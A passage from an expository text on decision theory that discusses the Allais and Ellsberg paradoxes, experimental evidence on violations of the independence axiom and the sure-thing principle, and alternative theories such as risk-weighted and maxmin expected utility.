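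The most disputed assumption is that only what can still happen matters. Once a black ball is drawn, she can no longer get g or h. The argument assumes that she then ranks e and f as she would if nobody had ever offered her g or h. Gustafsson relies on the same principle when he argues that a person with cyclic preferences cannot escape a money pump by sticking to a plan.

### The Allais problem

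Allais put the best-known counterexample to Savage at a conference in Paris in 1952. In Myerson's version there are four lotteries:

- f₁ = .10[$12m] + .90[$0]
- f₂ = .11[$1m] + .89[$0]
- f₃ = [$1m]
- f₄ = .10[$12m] + .89[$1m] + .01[$0]

Many people prefer f₁ to f₂, because 10% and 11% are close and $12 million is much more than $1 million. Many of them also prefer f₃ to f₄, because they do not want to risk a guaranteed $1 million. By 1.5B, they should then prefer ½f₁ + ½f₃ to ½f₂ + ½f₄. But these mixtures are the same lottery, since each gives a 5% chance of $12 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing.

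No utility function can fit both preferences. Changing f₂ to f₁ moves 10 percentage points of probability from $1 million to $12 million and one from $1 million to $0, and so does changing f₃ to f₄. Each change therefore alters expected utility by .10u($12m) + .01u($0) − .11u($1m). This amount must be positive if f₁ is preferred to f₂, but negative if f₃ is preferred to f₄.

Savage at first made the choices that Allais expected. He changed his mind after describing the lotteries as draws from 100 numbered tickets.

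| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | $0 | $12m | $0 |
| f₂ | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| f₃ | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| f₄ | $0 | $12m | $1m |

Within each pair, the last column is the same, so the choice matters only if one of the first 11 tickets comes up. On those tickets, f₁ pays the same as f₄, and f₂ pays the same as f₃. Savage concluded that he had "corrected an error".

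The table also shows how the reversal argument applies. Suppose someone first announces whether the winning ticket is among the first 11. If it is, the choice between f₁ and f₂ and the choice between f₃ and f₄ both become a choice between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $12 million. Whichever option a person prefers at that point, she will want to reverse one of her two original choices.

Allais did not think he had made a mistake. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* quotes him as holding that the one-in-100 chance of winning nothing has little effect in the choice between f₁ and f₂, where the chance of nothing is already 89%. In f₄, that extra 1% eliminates a certainty. On this view, the value of a prize on one ticket depends on what the other tickets pay, which contradicts independence. Mongin (2017) argues that Allais meant his example as a normative objection. Decision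 theorists began to treat it mainly as an empirical refutation of expected utility only in the late 1970s.

A defender of expected utility can try to explain the choices by describing the prizes more fully. Ticket 1 in f₄ might bring "$0 after turning down a sure million", which is worse than an ordinary $0. But the disappointment may have to be very large. If an ordinary $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $12 million has 1.2, then f₁ is worth .12 and f₂ is worth .11, while f₃ is worth 1 and f₄ is worth 1.01 minus 1% of the disappointment. Someone who prefers f₃ must therefore find the disappointment worse than the loss of the million. Some people might, but if $12 million has a utility of 2, the disappointment has to be more than nine times as bad as that loss.

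### How common the pattern is

Allais also proposed a simpler test for what economists call the common-ratio effect. Kahneman and Tversky used a version of it in 1979. Of 95 people, 80% preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both. At least 45% of these people must have switched.

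Results like these led economists to develop many alternatives to expected utility. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, put their number "well into double figures". However, the early experiments mostly used large imaginary prizes. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalyzed 81 experiments on Allais's main problem, drawn from 29 papers, and concluded that the Allais pattern is fragile.

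Experiments by Conlisk, by Huck and Müller, and by Baillon and colleagues are among those that show this best. In the table, the Allais pattern means choosing as Allais predicted, and the reverse pattern means taking the risk only when the alternative is a certain prize. Both patterns violate independence. The percentages are rounded.

| Experiment | People | Satisfied independence | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
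|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, imaginary millions | 236 | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, imaginary millions, lotteries described in three steps | 212 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Conlisk, small real prizes | 49 | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, imaginary millions | 401 | 51% | 34% | 16% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, real prizes up to about $28 | 524 | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| Baillon and colleagues, real prizes up to about $23 | 155 | 41% | 3% | 56% |

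If people's preferences satisfied expected utility but they sometimes made mistakes, and mistakes were equally likely in both choices, the Allais pattern and its reverse would be equally common. When the prizes are hypothetical millions, the Allais pattern is far more common, so mistakes of this kind cannot explain the difference.

The pattern is rarer when prizes are small, but small prizes are also a weaker test of independence. In Huck and Müller's version, the sure prize was a fifth of the top prize, or less than $6. Few people care much about guaranteeing themselves $6, so many will take the risk in both choices and satisfy independence. They might not do so with a million at stake.

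People also show the Allais pattern much less often when the lotteries are described in steps. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that presenting an option as a simple list of probabilities, rather than in steps or as frequencies, raises the share of people who show the pattern by 13.5 percentage points on average. The steps make it easier to see that the two choices have a part in common, so some people who violate independence may not have noticed the common part. But 28% of Conlisk's participants still violated independence in the three-step version.

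The Allais pattern also depends on how the probability taken from the middle prize is divided. In Allais's lotteries, almost all of it goes to the top prize. When experimenters divide it about equally between the top prize and nothing, the reverse pattern often becomes more common. Baillon and colleagues took 45 percentage points from the sure prize and gave 20 to the top prize and 25 to nothing, and more than half of their participants showed the reverse pattern. The Allais pattern is therefore fragile, but the reverse pattern also violates independence.

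Experience may help people satisfy independence. In *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, List and Haigh (2005) compared students with professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. The Allais pattern appeared in 43% of the 30 students but only 13% of the 54 traders. Another 17% of the traders showed the reverse pattern, so 30% of them still violated independence.

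It is also unclear what attracts people to f₃, since it is both the only one of the four lotteries with a certain result and the only one that cannot leave them with nothing. In laboratory experiments, Stecher et al. (2020) found evidence that people are averse to receiving nothing, but little or no evidence that they are especially attracted to certainty.

### Whether people correct themselves

Savage treated his own violation as a mistake, and experimenters have tested whether other people do the same. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people an Allais problem with imaginary prizes. They then showed the participants an argument for the choices each had not made and asked them to choose again. Violating the axiom remained the most common response.

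A later replication used real payments and 147 participants. Those who had violated the axiom read Savage's argument, and those who had satisfied it read Allais's. Before reading, 41% violated the axiom. Almost the same share did so afterwards, with 50 people showing the Allais pattern and 11 the reverse. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of its 60 readers, and Allais's persuaded 31 of its 87. Savage's worked especially well on people who had first shown the reverse pattern, which has no well-known defence.

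Each of these people read only one side, so some may have been deferring to the experimenter. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reduced this risk with 110 people, mostly Ohio State students. Before showing them any conflict, they asked them which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Participants saw each rule as a diagram with colored circles standing for lotteries. They could let the rule choose for them or choose for themselves, and either decision could affect what they earned. For comparison, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of independence reverses a person's preference whenever she mixes both lotteries with a third.

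Most participants (83%) selected independence, and only 14% selected its opposite. But 75% of those who selected independence then violated it at least once in their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. They also ran the test online with 500 people.

| Rule and experiment | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule |
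|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the rule. Across all six rules in the study, the ratio was more than three to one, which led Nielsen and Rehbeck to suggest that many violations are mistakes. But the online results for independence are almost identical to those for its opposite, a rule that makes no sense, so some people apparently change their choices to fit whatever rule they have selected.

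Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data one rule at a time. When resolving conflicts, people favored the real rule over its opposite for transitivity and for independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that someone who chooses A from A, B and C also choose A from A and B. Bayle and colleagues found no such evidence for independence. They suggest that rules about mixtures may be too complex for people to recognize a violation even when someone points it out.

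Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their online participants a test of cognitive reflection, which consists of questions with tempting wrong answers. Among people with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the rule. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the rule. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the people who think more carefully should have been more willing to correct their choices. This is a correlation in one experiment, but it doesn't support the idea that careful thinkers come to agree with Savage.

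The two experimental methods also test different things. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) explains that one introduces the axioms in abstract terms, while the other confronts people with arguments about their choices. Most people like independence in the abstract, but many are unwilling to follow it in the case that Allais chose. Someone can accept a general rule without having thought of its worst consequences, so their support for independence in the abstract is weak evidence that they ought to give up the choices that violate it.

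### Sticking to the original choice

The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen rejected the reversal argument. In a 1989 paper, Machina gave the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. This violates 1.5A, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be no better than either.

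Abigail wins the coin toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks whether she should therefore toss it again. She refuses because he has already had his chance. He can no longer win the first toss, but it still matters to her that he could have won it.

As with the friends who toss a coin for dinner, the usual reply is that getting the treat after a fair toss is a different prize, so she does not violate the axiom. But Machina applied the same idea to gambles about money, which do not involve fairness. He argued that a person with preferences like Allais's should still take account of risks she has already borne, even though she has escaped them.

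Suppose Machina's chooser holds f₃, learns that the winning ticket is among the first 11, and can swap her $1 million for a 10/11 chance of $12 million. She still compares the two complete lotteries, including the 89 tickets that can no longer win. Swapping would amount to having chosen f₄, and she prefers f₃, so she keeps the million. The argument against her fails because she doesn't want to reverse her choice.

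This view is harder to defend when we compare her with someone who has the same preferences but would have received nothing if one of the other 89 tickets had won. He too now has $1 million and the same offer, but he accepts it, because for him the complete lotteries are f₂ and f₁. They have the same money, chances and tastes, yet they choose differently because of tickets that did not win. In the mother's case, we can explain why the past matters, since Benjamin has a claim to a fair chance. It is much harder to see how the losing tickets could give one of these two people a reason to gamble and the other a reason not to.

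In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen gave a practical argument for resolute choice, which means sticking to the plan that looked best at the start. Someone who abandons her plan after the draw gets a lottery she had rejected, and someone who foresees this may have to give something up to prevent it. A resolute person avoids both problems, so she gets more of what she wanted when she made the plan.

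As with cyclic preferences, an opponent can grant that resolute people do better and still deny that each of their choices is rational. For instance, a person can benefit from being the kind who carries out threats, even if it isn't sensible to carry one out once it has failed. McClennen would reply that a standard of rationality is bad if it predictably leaves people worse off by their own judgment. It is also easier to be resolute with Allais's preferences than with cyclic ones, because someone with Allais's preferences can rank all four lotteries, including f₃ above f₄, while someone with cyclic preferences has no best option among the three to plan for.

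### Risk-weighted expected utility

Machina and McClennen defended ways of choosing after the draw. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak offered a theory of what to prefer before it. Expected utility evaluates a lottery by how much a person values each prize and how likely she thinks it is. Buchak adds a third factor, how much importance the person gives to the chance of doing better than the worst result.

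To calculate the risk-weighted expected utility of a lottery, or REU, we list its prizes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Then

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The person is certain to get at least u₁. Each further term is the gain from reaching the next prize, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of getting that prize or a better one. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement's value, so the person is cautious.

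Let r(p) = p², and let the utilities be 0 for $0, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $12 million.

| Lottery | Risk-weighted calculation | REU | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | .10² × 2 | .0200 | .20 |
| f₂ | .11² × 1 | .0121 | .11 |
| f₃ | 1 | 1.0000 | 1.00 |
| f₄ | .99² × 1 + .10² × (2 − 1) | .9901 | 1.09 |

This person makes both of Allais's choices, while an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would choose f₁ and f₄. The difference comes mostly from the 10% chance of $12 million. Replacing $1 million with $12 million at that probability adds .10 to the expected utility of f₄, but only .01 to its risk-weighted value. The 1% chance of nothing subtracts .0199 from the risk-weighted value, almost twice what it subtracts from the expected utility, so the gain is too small to make up for it. Her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and she always prefers a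 higher chance of a better prize, but she violates objective substitution.

Buchak thinks that a person may reasonably care about features of a whole gamble, such as its worst result or how spread out its results are. Two people could agree about how good and how likely each prize is, and still disagree about whether a small chance of disaster is worth taking. In expected utility theory, this has to be a disagreement about the value of the prizes. On that account, someone who turns down a gamble on $12 million must value the extra $11 million less, even if she says she would enjoy every dollar of it and simply doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing.

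Philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg (2017) object that winning $1 million is the beginning of a life that may go well or badly, not a final result, so f₃ is a gamble too. When they replaced each prize with a range of possible lives in one natural way, Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² no longer reproduced Allais's choices. This is a problem for that explanation of the choices, but expected utility still cannot reproduce them, because averaging over the possible lives first and then over the prizes gives the same result as averaging over everything at once.

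The reversal argument is a more direct challenge. Suppose the person in the table holds f₃ and learns that the winning ticket is among the first 11. Her sure million has a value of 1, and a 10/11 chance of $12 million now has a risk-weighted value of (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she wants to swap. If she foresees this, she knows that f₃ with the offer of a swap will give her f₄, so she would give up to .0099 of utility to prevent anyone from making the offer.

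She would pay the same amount to avoid information. If she learned before choosing between f₃ and f₄ whether the winning ticket was among the first 11, she would gamble if it was and take the million otherwise. This again gives her f₄, so she would rather choose f₃ without knowing. Free information before a decision never lowers an expected-utility maximizer's expected utility.

Buchak accepts that people who weigh risk in this way may sometimes turn down free information. Avoiding an offer can be sensible when someone expects temptation to distort her judgement, as when a dieter asks a waiter not to bring the dessert menu. But the person holding f₃ expects to be just as calm after the announcement, with the same utilities and attitude to risk, and to know more than she does now.

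## Subjective substitution: reasoning by cases without known probabilities

Objective substitution applies when a draw with known odds decides which of two lotteries a person gets. Myerson's axioms of subjective substitution apply when an event decides, and nobody needs to agree on its probability:

- 1.6A: if f ≽_S g and f ≽_T g, and S and T have no state in common, then f ≽_{S∪T} g.
- 1.6B: if f ≻_S g and f ≻_T g, and S and T have no state in common, then f ≻_{S∪T} g.

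Savage illustrated this kind of reasoning with a story quoted in *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. A businessman is thinking of buying a property, and he considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and also if he knew that the Republican would. He concludes that he should buy now, without having to decide which candidate is more likely to win.

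The two events must not overlap, or the reasoning could count some states twice. Suppose sun, cloud and rain are equally likely, and a bet pays the ice-cream vendor $30 if it is cloudy but costs her $20 if it is sunny or rainy. If she learns that it won't rain, or that it won't be sunny, she gains $5 on average from the bet. But if she learns nothing, she loses $3.33 on average. Both cases include the cloudy state, so reasoning by cases counts its $30 gain twice.

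### A known chance or an event

The objective axiom has four lotteries and the subjective one has only two, but relevance makes them closely parallel. Suppose the vendor considers selling ice cream at least as good as selling nothing if the weather is good, and selling umbrellas at least as good as selling nothing if it is bad. By relevance, the plan "ice cream if it is good, umbrellas if it is bad" is as good as selling ice cream given good weather, and as good as selling umbrellas given bad weather. The plan is therefore at least as good as selling nothing in either case, and by 1.6A it is at least as good overall. The previous section reached the same conclusion for ice cream and lemonade, using the wholesaler's coin.

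Everyone knows how much weight to give each part of the plan when it depends on the coin, but when it depends on the weather, the weights come from the vendor's own beliefs. The axiom applies whatever those beliefs are.

The strict axioms differ more. Under 1.5B, one strict preference is enough to make the mixture strictly better, because the better part has a known probability above zero. 1.6B requires both preferences to be strict, because the vendor may consider one of the events to have probability zero. Battigalli and Veronesi point out that, for this reason, a version of 1.6B needing only one strict preference does not follow from Myerson's axioms.

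### The sure-thing principle

Writers use the name "sure-thing principle" for both the businessman's reasoning by cases and a related idea, Savage's postulate P2, which requires people to ignore states in which two options give the same result. Suppose that f and g give the same results outside S, and let f′ and g′ be the options formed by changing only those results, in the same way for both. P2 requires that f ≽ g exactly when f′ ≽ g′.

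Most of this follows from 1.6A, relevance and the ordering axioms:

1. Suppose f ≻ g overall. If f were not strictly better given S, completeness would give g ≽_S f.
2. Outside S, f and g are identical, so relevance makes them equally good there. By 1.6A, g would then be at least as good as f overall, which contradicts step 1. So f ≻_S g.
3. Within S, f′ is identical to f and g′ to g. By relevance and transitivity, f′ ≻_S g′.
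4. Outside S, f′ and g′ are equally good. By 1.6A, f′ is at least as good as g′ overall.

Changing the common results therefore cannot reverse a strict preference, but it could still turn one into a tie, or a tie into a strict preference. For example, the vendor who judges every lottery by its worst prize is indifferent between a bet that pays $5 in sunshine and one that pays $3 in sunshine if both bets pay nothing in rain. If both pay $10 in rain instead, she prefers the bet that pays $5 in sunshine. She satisfies relevance, 1.6A and 1.6B, but violates Savage's principle.

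Strict objective substitution closes this gap. Suppose f ~ g but f′ ≻ g′. By 1.5B, ½f′ + ½g is strictly better than ½g′ + ½f. But these are the same lottery, since both are an even mixture of f and g within S, and of the old and new common results outside S. This proof uses only the vendor's overall ranking, so objective substitution can provide much of what subjective substitution provides. The same proof works if g ≻ f, so anyone whose preferences are complete but violate Savage's principle must also violate 1.5B. She can still satisfy subjective substitution, as the vendor who looks only at the worst prize does.

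### A holiday in Hawaii

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, tested whether people reason by cases. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) describe the experiment in *Reason-based choice*. Students imagined that they had just taken a tough exam and been offered a cheap five-day Christmas holiday in Hawaii. The offer would expire the next day. They could buy the holiday, decline it, or pay a non-refundable $5 to extend the offer by a day. One group imagined that they had passed, another that they had failed, and a third that the results would come out the day after the offer was due to expire.

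| What the student knows | Buy | Do not buy | Pay $5 to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed (67 students) | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed (67 students) | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| No result yet (66 students) | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Tversky and Shafir called this the disjunction effect and explained it by the students' reasons for buying. A student who has passed can take the holiday as a reward, and one who has failed can take it as a consolation. A student who doesn't know the result has neither reason yet, though she will have one before she flies. If she would buy whether she passed or failed, waiting gets her the same holiday for $5 more, so paying to wait violates 1.6B.

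Waiting makes sense for a student who would buy after one result but not the other. To find out how common such preferences were, the researchers asked another 123 people about both results, and two thirds gave the same answer each time. They concluded that the remaining third was too small to explain why 61% paid to wait.

However, about 30% of students paid to wait even when they already knew their result, presumably because they wanted more time to think. If none of them were among the third who would change their answer, the two groups together would make up about 63% of students, enough to explain the result without anyone violating the axiom. The groups probably overlap, so some students probably did violate it, but we cannot work out how many from these percentages.

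A second experiment avoids this problem because the same 98 students answered every version and nobody could pay to wait. They imagined having played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and decided whether to play it again. When told they had won, 69% accepted, as did 59% when told they had lost, but only 36% accepted when they did not know the result. The most common pattern, which 27% of the students showed, was to accept after either known result but refuse when the result was unknown.

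The researchers then raised both results of the first gamble by $400, so that players would be ahead either way. The drop disappeared, and 73% accepted when they did not know the result, compared with 69% and 75% when they did. This supports the explanation by reasons, since people now had the same reason to play in both cases.

The holiday result has held up better than the gamble result. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated both experiments online with 890 people and measured the effect on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The holiday effect was 0.30, compared with 0.22 originally. The gamble result, which is the clearer test of the axiom, failed to replicate. Its effect was 0.11, compared with 0.26 originally, and the margin of error included zero.

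Even if the effect is real, it is a poor argument against the axiom as a standard of rationality. Tversky and Shafir found that people satisfied the sure-thing principle once they were aware of what they would prefer after each outcome. Those who had violated it had failed to think through the cases.

### When the choice changes the chances

Reasoning by cases can lead to bad decisions if the choice affects which case will occur. Suppose a student is deciding whether to revise for an exam. Passing adds 10 to her utility and revising subtracts 1. Revising also raises her chance of passing from 40% to 80%, so her expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 if she revises and 0.4 × 10 = 4 if she doesn't. But if she reasons by cases, she will decide not to revise, because she would rather not have revised whether she passes or fails.

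In Myerson's model, a state is a fact about the world that her choice does not influence, so it is a mistake to treat "pass" and "fail" as states. Assuming that revision never hurts, there are three states.

| State | Probability | Utility if she revises | Utility if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pass either way | 0.4 | 9 | 10 |
| She would pass only if she revised | 0.4 | 9 | 0 |
| She would fail either way | 0.2 | −1 | 0 |

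Revising is much better in the middle state, so Axiom 1.6B no longer implies that skipping it is better. The businessman's argument similarly assumes that buying the property won't affect the election. He would need to reason more carefully if he were choosing between the property and a large campaign donation.

The prisoner's dilemma is a harder case. In this two-player game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Shafir and colleagues report an experiment in which 80 people played a series of these games for real money, facing a different stranger in each game. Only 3% cooperated when they knew the other player had defected, and 16% when they knew the other had cooperated. When they did not know, 37% cooperated.

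A player's choice cannot influence a stranger who decides separately, so this looks like a violation of the axiom. But some players may have taken their own willingness to cooperate as a sign that others would cooperate. Evidential decision theorists, who think people should choose the act that would be the best news, may accept this as a reason to cooperate. They would have to limit the axiom to events that the choice neither influences nor gives evidence about.

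### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that people often stand by after thinking them over. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays, say, $90.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $90 | $0 | $90 |
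| On black or yellow | $0 | $90 | $90 |

Many people prefer to bet on red rather than black, because they know that 30 balls are red, while anywhere from 0 to 60 could be black. Many of them also prefer to bet on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow", because they know that 60 balls win the first bet, while anywhere from 30 to 90 could win the second. Kopylov explains in *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains* that no probabilities fit both choices. The first choice implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that black is more probable than red, since yellow wins either bet.

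These choices violate 1.6A. Let S be "not yellow" and T be "yellow". The bets on red and black pay the same given T, so if black were at least as good as red given S, 1.6A would make it at least as good overall. Someone who prefers red overall must therefore prefer it given S. Adding yellow to both bets changes nothing given S, so she must also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" given S. Given T, both of these bets pay $90. By 1.6A, "red or yellow" is then at least as good overall, which contradicts her preference for "black or yellow".

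The table resembles Savage's table of numbered tickets for the Allais problem, in which a column that is the same for both options also changes people's choices. People know every probability in the Allais problem, but here they avoid the bets with unknown odds, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion.

Savage decided that his own choices in the Allais problem were an error, but the urn seems to have troubled him more. In Ellsberg's account, quoted by Kopylov, some sophisticated people, including the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms or said they would. Others violated them cheerfully. Savage was among those who violated them "sadly but persistently", at least when Ellsberg last tested him. This is an anecdote about a few people, but it counts against the idea that anyone who understands the axiom will want to follow it.

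### The All-Star game

Myerson gives a simpler example, in which someone who knows almost nothing about American baseball can bet on the All-Star game between the American League and the National League. Let a be an even bet of $100 on the American League, n the same bet on the National League, and c a $100 bet on a fair coin. Many people prefer c to both a and n.

But if she tosses a coin to decide which league to back, she gets the mixture ½a + ½n. Whichever league wins, this gives her an even chance of winning or losing $100, so in Myerson's model it is the same lottery as c. Since she prefers c to both a and n, 1.5B implies that she prefers ½c + ½c to ½a + ½n, which would mean that she prefers c to itself.

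Her preferences violate strict objective substitution, but they need not violate subjective substitution. If she learned that the American League would win, she would prefer a to c, and if she learned that the National League would win, she would prefer c to a. Because her preference depends on which league wins, 1.6A doesn't apply. The same is true of c and n.

She could object that the order of events matters. Tossing the coin after the game gives her a known even chance whoever has won, while tossing it before the game leaves her backing a league she knows nothing about. This objection would let her keep 1.5B, but she would have to reject Myerson's assumption that the timing of a lottery makes no difference. She would also have to explain why tossing the coin early is worse, when it gives her the same even chance of winning in either state.

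### One preference, two axioms

The axiom that an ambiguity-averse person violates can depend on how a theorist describes her options. Gilboa (1987), in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, discusses another of Ellsberg's examples. Urn A has 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B has 100 balls that are red or black in an unknown proportion. A person chooses an urn and a colour, and wins $10 if she draws that colour. Suppose she doesn't mind which colour she bets on but prefers urn A to urn B.

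If we treat urn A as a lottery with known probabilities, it is like the coin in the baseball example. An even mixture of "red from B" and "black from B" gives her a 50% chance of winning no matter what urn B contains, so her preference for urn A violates Axiom 1.5B.

Savage's model has no known probabilities, so Gilboa makes the colour of each urn's ball part of the state.

| Bet | A red, B red | A red, B black | A black, B red | A black, B black |
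|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red from A | $10 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Black from A | $0 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Red from B | $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Black from B | $0 | $10 | $0 | $10 |

She prefers "red from A" to "red from B". These bets pay the same when the two balls match, so by 1.6A she must prefer "red from A" when the balls differ. In that case, "red from A" pays the same as "black from B", and "red from B" pays the same as "black from A", so she must also prefer "black from B" to "black from A". The two black bets also pay the same when the balls match, so by 1.6A "black from B" must be at least as good overall. This contradicts her preference for "black from A".

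Her attitude to the urns is the same in both descriptions, so the baseball example doesn't show that she objects only to mixing, and the table doesn't show that she objects only to reasoning by cases. Theorists who want to allow ambiguity aversion have to weaken whichever axiom excludes it in their model. Gilboa explains that David Schmeidler, who used Anscombe and Aumann's lotteries, restricted independence. Gilboa's own model had no such lotteries, and he replaced the sure-thing principle instead.

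Both restrict their axioms to options that never move in opposite directions from one state to another. Bets on the two leagues do move in opposite directions, because each wins where the other loses, so combining them removes the ambiguity. On this view, a mixture can reasonably be better than either of its parts when one part protects against the other.

### Preparing for the worst

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a widely used rule for such preferences in 1989. Under maxmin expected utility, a person has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one. She calculates the expected utility of an option under each distribution in C, and judges the option by the lowest result:

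V(f) = min over p in C of Σₜ p(t) Σₓ f(x|t)u(x).

She then chooses the option with the highest V. In Ellsberg's urn, with a $90 prize, each winning ball adds $1 to a bet's expected value. If her utility is proportional to money, she values each bet at $1 times the smallest number of winning balls she considers possible.

| Bet | If 0 to 60 balls may be black | If 20 to 40 balls may be black |
|---|---|---|
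| On red | $30 | $30 |
| On black | $0 | $20 |
| On red or yellow | $30 | $50 |
| On black or yellow | $60 | $60 |

In both columns, she prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as people usually do, so the rule can explain these choices without extreme pessimism. It can also explain the baseball bets. If her probabilities for an American League win range from 0.4 to 0.6, she values a bet on either league at 0.4 × $100 − 0.6 × $100 = −$20, and a bet on the coin at $0.

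Supporters of the rule can argue that one probability would misrepresent what she knows. Nothing she has learned about the urn favours 30 black balls over 25 or 35, yet expected utility requires her to act as if she had settled on one probability. In the passage that Kopylov quotes, Ellsberg suggested not applying Savage's axioms in identifiable circumstances where they don't seem acceptable, though he did not think that people should abandon them altogether.

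A person with a set of probabilities could also follow Bewley's model, described in the section on completeness, and prefer one bet to another only if every probability in the set favours it. She then could not rank red against black, or "red or yellow" against "black or yellow". She could choose as Ellsberg expected without violating either substitution axiom, because she would be picking between bets she cannot rank. Unclear evidence doesn't force her to give up substitution, but she must give up either substitution or completeness if she lets the whole set guide her choices.

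### Changing plans and refusing information

The maxmin rule can also lead people to change their plans. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, gives an example that can be restated with Ellsberg's colours. Suppose someone will win $90 if the ball is yellow. If it is not, she will learn this and then bet on red or black, again for $90. She considers anything from 0 to 60 black balls possible.

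At the start, planning to bet on black amounts to a bet on "black or yellow", worth $60, while planning to bet on red amounts to a bet on "red or yellow", worth $30, so she plans to bet on black. If she then learns that the ball is not yellow, she updates every probability in her set. The probability of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3. A bet on red is now worth $30 and a bet on black nothing, so she switches to red.

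Suppose she foresees this and can instead take a safe option that pays $45 if the ball is red or black and $90 if it is yellow. This option is worth $45 to her, because in the worst case there are no yellow balls. She prefers her original plan, worth $60, but she knows she won't carry it out and would end up with a bet worth only $30, so she takes the safe option. With a single probability distribution and the same attitude to money, she would never strictly prefer the safe option, because betting on the likelier of red and black would be worth at least as much.

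She would also refuse free information. If she has to choose between red and black before learning whether the ball is yellow, she can keep to her plan and get a bet worth $60. If she finds out first, she gets a bet worth $30, so she would pay up to $30 not to know.

Siniscalchi replies that a person with such preferences can still make coherent choices through consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan that she will actually follow. If she turns down information, she does so to prevent a later choice she disapproves of, not because she dislikes knowing more. This explains her behaviour, but it doesn't show that her preferences are reasonable. Like the person with Buchak's attitude to risk, she is trying to prevent a choice that she expects to make when she is calm and better informed.

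She could also avoid changing her mind by letting her later preferences depend on what she would have won. After learning that the ball is not yellow, she would bet on black if yellow would have paid $90, and on red if yellow would have paid nothing. This would violate relevance, because her ranking of the same bets within "not yellow" would depend on what they paid if the ball were yellow. Machina's chooser similarly lets later preferences depend on risks that are already past.

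### Who is offering the bet?

Myerson does not think such choices are a reason to abandon the axioms. He suggests that people who face an unfamiliar problem may respond to a "salient perturbation" of it, a similar problem that they know better. For example, someone who offers a bet on a baseball game usually knows something about baseball. People learn to be wary of such offers, and they may remain wary even when the person offering the bet has no advantage.

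Suppose that one league has a 60% chance of winning and that only the person offering the bet knows which one. If he always offers the vendor even odds on the weaker league, she has a 40% chance of winning and loses $20 on average for every $100 she bets. She should therefore refuse whether he offers her a bet on the American League or the National League. She has no such reason to refuse a coin toss, because he doesn't know how the coin will land. Preferring the coin toss to either bet is then consistent with expected utility, because his offer of a bet on a league is evidence that the league is weaker.

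This reason no longer applies if she can choose the league herself, because she could then toss a coin to decide and his knowledge could not hurt her. In Gilboa's example, the bettor also names the colour, so nobody can put the wrong balls in urn B in advance. If people still prefer urn A, Myerson can say that they are following a habit from situations where it was justified.

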